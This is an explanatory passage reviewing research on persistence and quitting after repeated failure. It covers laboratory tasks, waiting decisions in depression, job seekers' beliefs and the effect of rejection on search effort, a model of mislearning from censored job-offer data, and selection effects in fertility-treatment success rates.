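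Emotion may also play a part. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) reviews a century of research on how animals and people react when an expected reward does not come. In a 1928 experiment, monkeys that expected a banana refused lettuce, which they would normally have eaten. Green and colleagues distinguish this frustration from the absence of a reward that was never expected. They argue that frustration is useful because it pushes an animal to give up on what no longer works and look elsewhere. Someone who has learned to expect misses should feel less frustration at each one.

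These findings are compatible with the experiments with the keys because the two concern different periods. While rewards are still coming, people try less when the rewards are rare, because trying looks unattractive. After the rewards end, people who are used to rare ones take longer to notice, so they keep trying for longer. Irregular rewards have both effects in laboratory games with two buttons, and the drop in trying while the rewards last can easily outweigh the extra persistence afterwards. Irregular rewards sustain trying better when the alternative is poor.

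Whether a dry spell makes someone quit may depend on whether they succeeded before it. A person who starts with 20 misses has no success to remember, but someone who has the same 20 misses after several successes has a reason to expect another. Losses can keep people going even without that expectation. The roulette players, for example, raised their bets during losing streaks although they did not become more confident.

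### Quitting an unsolvable problem

In several laboratory tasks, people give up too late. *Conditions under which college students cease learning* (Coldren, 2023) showed students pairs of abstract shapes that differed in four features and asked them to find the one feature that made a shape correct. After each answer, the computer told them whether they were right. One of the three problems had no solution, because the feedback did not depend on any feature. Students could quit at any time, and the problem ended after 64 trials if they didn't. The table covers five experiments, each with different students.

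| Conditions | Students | Continued the unsolvable problem to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to get as many right in a row as possible | 67 | 69% |
| Asked to go on until they felt confident | 39 | 74% |
| Unsolvable problem came first | 41 | 73% |
| "Correct" on 25% of trials, down from 50% | 32 | 50% |
| Five minutes for all three problems | 41 | 46% |

Four features with two forms each allow only eight possible rules, and someone with a perfect memory would usually have ruled them all out within about eight trials. Most students carried on for 64 trials. More of them quit when a quarter of trials counted as correct (16 of 32) than when half did (11 of 41). An account based on reward prevalence would predict this difference, but the evidence for it is borderline.

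Coldren describes the students' persistence as inefficient and considers explanations such as sunk costs and a preference for staying on the present course. But the students had not been warned that a problem might have no solution. In an earlier study that gave this warning, people abandoned unsolvable problems fairly quickly. In the first experiment, 72% of the students also kept working to the end on a problem that they could solve but that never stopped, so many may have been completing the exercise without hoping for a breakthrough. They also had no better use for their time until the five-minute limit gave them a reason to save it.

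### Quitting in depression

Deciding whether to try again after a miss differs from deciding how long to continue a try already under way, and people can be poor at one and better at the other. In *When to quit*, Tsypes, McGuire and Dombrovski (2026) measured both in 277 adults aged 42 to 92. Of these, 68 had no history of mental illness and 209 had depression. Among those with depression, 87 had attempted suicide, 59 had had suicidal thoughts but made no attempt, and 63 had had neither.

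For five minutes, participants could either wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and move on to the next trial. The larger reward was equally likely to arrive after 1, 2, 3 or 20 seconds, though nobody told them this. The best plan was to wait up to three seconds, which brought the larger reward three times in four, and otherwise take the smaller one. After three seconds without the reward, the only possibility left was the 20-second delay, so participants had good reason to stop waiting. But one unsuccessful wait was no reason not to wait on the next trial, because the trials were independent.

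In every group, people were more likely to take the smaller reward immediately if they had quit before the larger one arrived on the previous trial. This tendency was strongest among people who had attempted suicide. Once they had begun to wait, most participants waited too long. People without depression waited an average of 2.2 seconds past the three-second mark, and the three groups with depression waited 2.6 to 2.8 seconds past it. In a fuller statistical analysis, depressed people with past suicide attempts and those with no suicidal history waited reliably longer than people without depression, while those with suicidal thoughts alone fell in between.

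So the same people could give up too readily after a miss and hold on too long once they had started. A single persistence score would have hidden both tendencies. Avoiding the next trial because the last one failed resembles the dry-spell illusion, but participants had to learn the odds as they played, so an early miss could reasonably have made them more doubtful.

Tsypes and colleagues tested only a game in which short waits were best. An earlier study by other researchers found that people with major depression waited less than others in a game that rewarded long waits. This suggests that depression makes it harder to judge when to stop, rather than simply making people quit sooner. Tsypes and colleagues compared groups at one point in time and used small sums of money, so their study cannot predict who is at risk of suicide. They say they don't yet know whether the pattern holds during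 a real crisis.

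## Long searches outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, people learned the result of a try within seconds and knew that little else would change before the next. Someone looking for work may send applications for months while her savings shrink and the job market changes. Economists have surveyed job seekers and run experiments with them for years, so job search is a good setting for studying how people interpret a dry spell when a lot depends on the outcome.

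Long dry spells are normal in job search. In *Feedback, Confidence and Job Search Behavior* (Tekleselassie, Witte and colleagues, 2025), job seekers in Addis Ababa received fewer than three offers for every 100 applications. The rate may be even lower in South Africa. *Ignorance is bliss?* (Zizzamia, 2025) cites a survey of young job seekers there who sent about ten applications a week and received 0.17 offers a month, a success rate of roughly 0.4%. If each application independently had that chance of success, half of these job seekers would still have no offer after 173 applications, or about four months.

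### Are the tries independent?

Unlike a failed roll of a die, a failed month of job searching could lower the chance of success in the next one, because employers may treat a long gap in a CV as a bad sign and skills may fade. He and Kircher (2024) report in *Understanding Expectations in Job Search* that in the United States, the share of unemployed people who find work each month falls by about 20% a month during the first half year of unemployment. If 30% found work in the first month, for example, 24% of those remaining would find it in the second.

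But this figure describes the whole group, which changes as people leave it. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs on the same day. Half of them have a 50% chance of finding work each month, the other half have a 10% chance, and these chances never change.

| Month | Still looking, 50% chance | Still looking, 10% chance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 30% |
| 2 | 250 | 450 | 24% |
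| 3 | 125 | 405 | 19% |
| 4 | 63 | 365 | 16% |
| 5 | 31 | 328 | 13% |
| 6 | 16 | 295 | 12% |

The average chance of finding work falls by 60% in five months, although nobody's prospects have worsened. People who find work early leave the pool, so those who remain are mostly the ones with a 10% chance. Economists call this dynamic selection.

Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2020), in *Job Seekers’ Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, write the fall in the average as the sum of two parts. If T₁ is a person's chance in one month and T₂ her chance in the next, the fall equals

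E(T₁ − T₂) + cov(T₁, T₂)/(1 − E(T₁)),

where E and cov, the average and the covariance, cover everyone looking for work in the first month. The first term is the average drop in people's own chances. The second is selection, which is large when people differ a lot and their differences last. In the example the first term is zero. The covariance is 0.04, and dividing it by 0.7 gives 5.7 percentage points, the fall from 30% to 24.3%.

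Researchers can observe whether a person found a job, but not what her chance of finding one was. Mueller and colleagues therefore used job seekers' own expectations. If people who say they have better chances find work more often, their chances must really differ, and the strength of the link sets a minimum for how much.

The main data come from a monthly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which included 948 unemployed people between 2012 and 2019. Of the tenth of job seekers who gave the lowest estimates of their chance of finding work within three months, 18% found it, compared with 72% of the tenth who gave the highest. Differences between job seekers as large as these answers suggest would explain about half of the early fall in job finding. In a fuller statistical model, selection explains 85% of the fall, but the standard error is 36 percentage points, so a share of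 one half would also fit the data.

Other evidence suggests that a person's own chances of finding work do fall as unemployment continues. In some experiments with invented CVs, employers responded much less often to applicants who had been out of work for longer. Mueller and colleagues note that other experiments of this kind have had different results, and that applicants who get fewer replies are not necessarily less likely to find a job.

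Even if selection explained the whole decline, job seekers would still have reason to take their failures into account. Someone in the example who does not know which half she belongs to should first estimate her monthly chance of finding a job at 30%. She should lower that estimate to 12% by the sixth month, as in the table's last column, because each month without a job makes it more likely that she belongs to the slower half.

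### What job seekers believe about their chances

Most job seekers do not seem to lower their estimates in this way. Mueller and colleagues compared each person's answers to the same question over several months. In the New York Fed's survey, people's estimated chance of finding work within three months rose by 0.2 percentage points for each extra month without work, which is not a reliable change. In a survey of people claiming unemployment benefits in New Jersey in 2009 and 2010, the estimated chance of finding work within a month rose by a statistically significant 2.2 percentage points a month.

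People who had just become unemployed judged their chances of finding work about right on average, but the long-term unemployed greatly overestimated theirs. Mueller and colleagues estimate that mistaken beliefs account for 11% to 12% of the rate of long-term unemployment relative to short-term unemployment, because people who misjudge their prospects search in ways that do not suit them.

He and Kircher reached an apparently opposite result with the same New York Fed survey. In each interview, unemployed people estimated their chance of finding an acceptable job, and the averages were about 60% within 12 months and 40% within three. If people expected a 40% chance in every three-month period, they should put their chance over a year at 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). He and Kircher infer that people expect their chances to worsen, and calculate that the average job seeker expects her monthly chance to fall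 by 18% with each further month without work.

The two findings are compatible because Mueller and colleagues tracked how estimates changed over time, while He and Kircher measured what people thought about their future on a single day. A person can expect to be worse off in three months and then, three months later, feel as hopeful as she did at the start.

The 18% may have another explanation. People often underestimate the chance of at least one success in many tries, as they did with Yousif and Keil's jar of marbles. A job seeker who makes this mistake will give too low a figure for 12 months and will seem to expect her chances to decline. He and Kircher give three replies. Most people in the survey could handle numerical questions, including one on compound interest. The New Jersey survey, which asked about the next four weeks and the expected length of the search, also yields 18%. The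 strongest reply comes from He and Kircher's online survey of 272 job seekers, which required no compounding because it asked separately about the next three months and the three months after that. People gave the earlier period better odds.

Job seekers foresee an 18% loss of confidence every month but never report it. He and Kircher think good news cancels the loss. During the survey, unemployment in the United States was falling by about 0.6% of its level each month, while job seekers on average expected no change. Those most surprised by the falling rate raised the estimates of their own chances most, and when He and Kircher scaled up this effect, the average surprise accounted for a rise of 17%. People who had no pleasant surprise did report worsening chances over time.

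This explanation requires people to react strongly to a small piece of news. When the unemployment rate is 6%, a fall of 0.6% takes it to about 5.96%. He and Kircher acknowledge that a standard model of the job market would predict a much smaller reaction, and conclude that people overreact to recent news. Mueller and colleagues, however, found that estimates held steady even after allowing for changes in the wider job market. People may know in the abstract that long searches go badly, but answer questions about next month according to how they feel today.

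In either case, the surveys show little sign that a dry spell drives the average job seeker to despair. The more common mistake is to learn too little from it. Some economists see the gambler's fallacy in the rising estimates from New Jersey, but a job seeker doesn't know her success rate, so her hope isn't strictly the fallacy.

### What rejection does to effort

A person can remain hopeful about her chances and still stop applying because rejection is unpleasant. Zizzamia became interested in this possibility while surveying interns in South Africa. More than half thought their employer was highly likely to keep them on, but fewer than 5% of them got to stay, and hardly any were looking for another job.

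In 2022 Zizzamia ran an experiment in Cape Town with 203 young people, most of them on short paid training contracts. In each of eight rounds of a game, they chose between searching for a new job and focusing on their current one, then had 40 seconds to move sliders on a screen to a target. Each correctly placed slider raised their chance of an offer by a third of a percentage point, whichever option they had chosen. The typical player placed 12, for a 4% chance. A new job paid 55 rand (about $3.30) and keeping the current one paid 50, so searching was always the better choice.

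The options also differed in feedback. Players who searched learned after every round whether they had an offer, and usually they did not, while players who stayed learned nothing until the end of the game. Zizzamia explained the odds in advance and required players to pass a test on them before starting, so they could learn nothing new about their chance of success from rejections.

About 65% of players searched in the first round, falling to about 45% by the sixth. Zizzamia compared this with two other versions of the game. In one, staying paid 55 rand and searching paid 50. In the other, searching paid more, but players heard nothing until the end.

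| Version | Searched in round 1 | Average over all rounds | Changed strategy once, for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying pays more | 37% | 33% | 16% |
| Searching pays more, results every round | 64% | 52% | 24% |
| Searching pays more, results at the end | 68% | 62% | 5% |

When players learned of their rejections only at the end, they kept searching. After adjusting for differences between players and for their luck in earlier games, Zizzamia estimates that hearing about each rejection cut searching by 15 to 18 percentage points. Players still placed 11 or 12 sliders per round throughout, whether or not they had just failed.

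This is the clearest evidence in these studies for something like the dry-spell illusion, because the odds were fixed, players knew them, and misses still discouraged them. It also differs from learned helplessness, since players could see that their effort raised their chances. Zizzamia's explanation is that people accept a loss to avoid news that threatens their view of themselves. Consistent with this, players who were most confident of being kept on in their real jobs were quicker to stop searching after a rejection.

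But staying throughout cost the typical player only about 1.4 rand (8 US cents) on average, because she had a 28% chance of an offer over a full game. And staying had the same chance of success as searching, so players stopped hearing about their failures more than they stopped trying. The version with results only at the end is also a weaker comparison than it looks, because Zizzamia added it during the fieldwork and only 121 people played it. They played it in a later session, so its place in the order was not random.

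Real job seekers may also get less feedback than the players did. Tekleselassie and colleagues point out that employers rarely reply to applicants they don't plan to interview. Silence may hurt less than a rejection, but it gives people less to learn from.

### Telling job seekers where they stand

If people misjudge their prospects, better information might help them search for the right length of time. Tekleselassie and colleagues tested this with 2,537 people who had applied for jobs through a recruitment agency in Addis Ababa. Everyone took a reasoning test that employers value and guessed how many out of ten similar job seekers would score lower. About two thirds guessed too high. Two weeks later, a randomly chosen half learned their actual rank by telephone.

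Six weeks after the call, people who had underrated themselves or guessed their rank correctly were five percentage points more likely to be looking for work than similar people who had not learned their rank, and they sent 1.3 more applications a month. People who had overrated themselves lowered their estimate of their rank but did not search less. Employment and earnings improved reliably only among the underconfident people who had said beforehand that they would pay to know their result. Their employment rose by four percentage points, or about 20%.

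So good news about their ability encouraged job seekers and bad news did not discourage them, but they may not have connected either with their chances of finding work. *Matching frictions and distorted beliefs*, an article in the Economic Journal, describes a trial that gave job seekers more direct information about those chances. Job fairs led to few hires and lowered job seekers' expectations, which had been too high. Yet the people who attended then searched harder, and those with less education were more likely to find work. People who expected an easy search may try harder when they learn that it will be difficult.

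Lower expectations do not always have this effect. He, Roel and Weng (2023), in *How Many Others Apply for the Jobs I Am Applying for?*, told users of a Chinese job board how many applications the average vacancy in their preferred occupation had received in the previous month. Most users' estimates had been far off, and they corrected them. People who came to expect more competition said they would apply for more jobs, but the site's records show no change in the number of applications they made. Those who already had a job became choosier, perhaps because they could risk holding out for a better one.

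Encouraging people without giving them information can do harm. *Motivating Job Seekers. A Field Experiment* (Cockx, Egebark and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 200,720 job seekers to different emails or none. Some emails appealed to people's own goals and others stressed outside pressure. According to *Motivating Job Seekers* (2026), a summary from the Dutch research centre ROA, 72% of recipients opened the emails, and both kinds made people better at filing the reports the employment service required. Neither kind helped people find work, and the supportive emails reduced applications and slightly lowered employment.

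Giving job seekers information about pay has had better results. In Altmann, Mahlstedt and colleagues (2026), *Wage Expectations and Job Search*, people who had been too pessimistic about wages responded by holding out for more money and applying closer to home, and they found jobs faster.

None of these trials told people how often job seekers like them succeed, which is the number a person in a dry spell most needs. Briscese, Topa and Zanella (2025) registered a trial that does, *Job seekers’ beliefs, search behavior, and labor market outcomes*. They planned to survey at least 2,000 new claimants of unemployment benefits and show half of them the re-employment rate for people of the same sex, age group and education. The trial ended in June 2025, and its registry entry gives no results.

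### How expecting reversals can make people settle too soon

Searchers also learn from people who searched before them, and this can mislead them if they expect luck to reverse. The economist Kevin He models this in *Mislearning from Censored Data*. Each person receives one offer and either accepts it or turns it down and takes a second. The two offers are independent, but people believe that a poor first offer makes a good second one more likely. They then tell the next person what they learned about the market.

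In this illustration, weekly wage offers average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. Waiting costs nothing, and an offer is lost once refused. If the first offer is below average, people expect the second to be above average by a fifth of the shortfall.

1. The first searchers have the right idea of the market. They accept any first offer of 1,000 or more and refuse the rest.
2. The offers they refuse average 920. They expect luck to make up a fifth of the missing 80, so they look forward to second offers of 1,016 on average.
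3. The second offers average 1,000. The searchers are disappointed, blame the market, and tell their successors that later offers average only 984.
4. The successors lower their sights and accept any first offer above 987. The offers they refuse are worse on average than before, so they expect a bigger rebound and their disappointment is greater.

The process settles when people believe that later offers average 982 and accept any first offer above 985. In general, the believed average is below the true one by γ(μ − m), where μ is the true average of first offers, m is the average of the first offers that people refuse, and γ is the share of a shortfall that they expect luck to make up.

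The error survives because people see only half the evidence against it. Those who get a good first offer take it, so nobody finds out that a second offer after a good one would have been as good as any other. If everyone saw both offers, surprises after good and bad first offers would balance and people would judge the market correctly. Someone without the gambler's fallacy would judge it correctly even without seeing the missing offers.

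The model therefore has the unusual policy implication that paying people to search for longer, for instance through more generous unemployment benefits, should make their beliefs more accurate. They would turn down more middling offers, see what followed, and pass on a less pessimistic view. People who are unsure how much offers vary also end up less pessimistic, because they attribute part of their surprise to a wide spread of offers, and a wide spread makes waiting more attractive.

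In this example, accepting 985 instead of holding out for 1,000 costs a searcher less than 1 a week on average, because the mistake changes her decision only when the first offer is already close to the average second offer. A stronger belief in reversals would cost her more. People in the model stop searching by accepting a job too readily, so the model does not explain why anyone would stop looking without a job.

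The evidence from real job seekers is mixed. *Mislearning from Censored Data* cites a survey by Mueller and colleagues in which people who had just lost their jobs seemed to underestimate their chances of finding work, as the paper's model predicts, but Mueller and colleagues describe those answers as unbiased. The model also implies that people who go on to a second offer have accurate expectations on average, because their pessimism about the market offsets their hope of a rebound. The long-term unemployed in the survey, however, were much too hopeful. The comparison is imperfect because the survey asked about the chance of finding a job and the model is about the quality of offers.

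### Success rates for repeated fertility treatment

After several failed rounds of fertility treatment, a couple who look up success rates for each attempt face the same problem of selection. Couples with good chances tend to succeed early and stop treatment, so the success rate for later attempts can fall even if no couple's chance does. A couple's own chance can also fall between attempts as they age.

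Many couples stop treatment without having a baby, which further complicates success rates for repeated treatment. Suppose 100 couples start treatment and 30 succeed on the first attempt. Of the other 70, half stop and half try again, and 10 of the 35 who try again succeed. After two attempts, 40 couples have a baby. Had the 35 who stopped also tried again, the total would have been 50 if they had succeeded at the same rate, and still 40 if they had no chance of success.

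The chance of success within two attempts is therefore between 40% and 50%, depending on why couples stopped. It is closer to 50% if they ran out of money or energy, and closer to 40% if their doctors told them more treatment would not work. The range widens with each further attempt because more couples have stopped.

A couple deciding whether to keep trying may learn more about their chances from their age and medical results than from the number of attempts so far. They can also reasonably stop if another round would exhaust them or use up their savings, even if their chance is as good as it was the first time.
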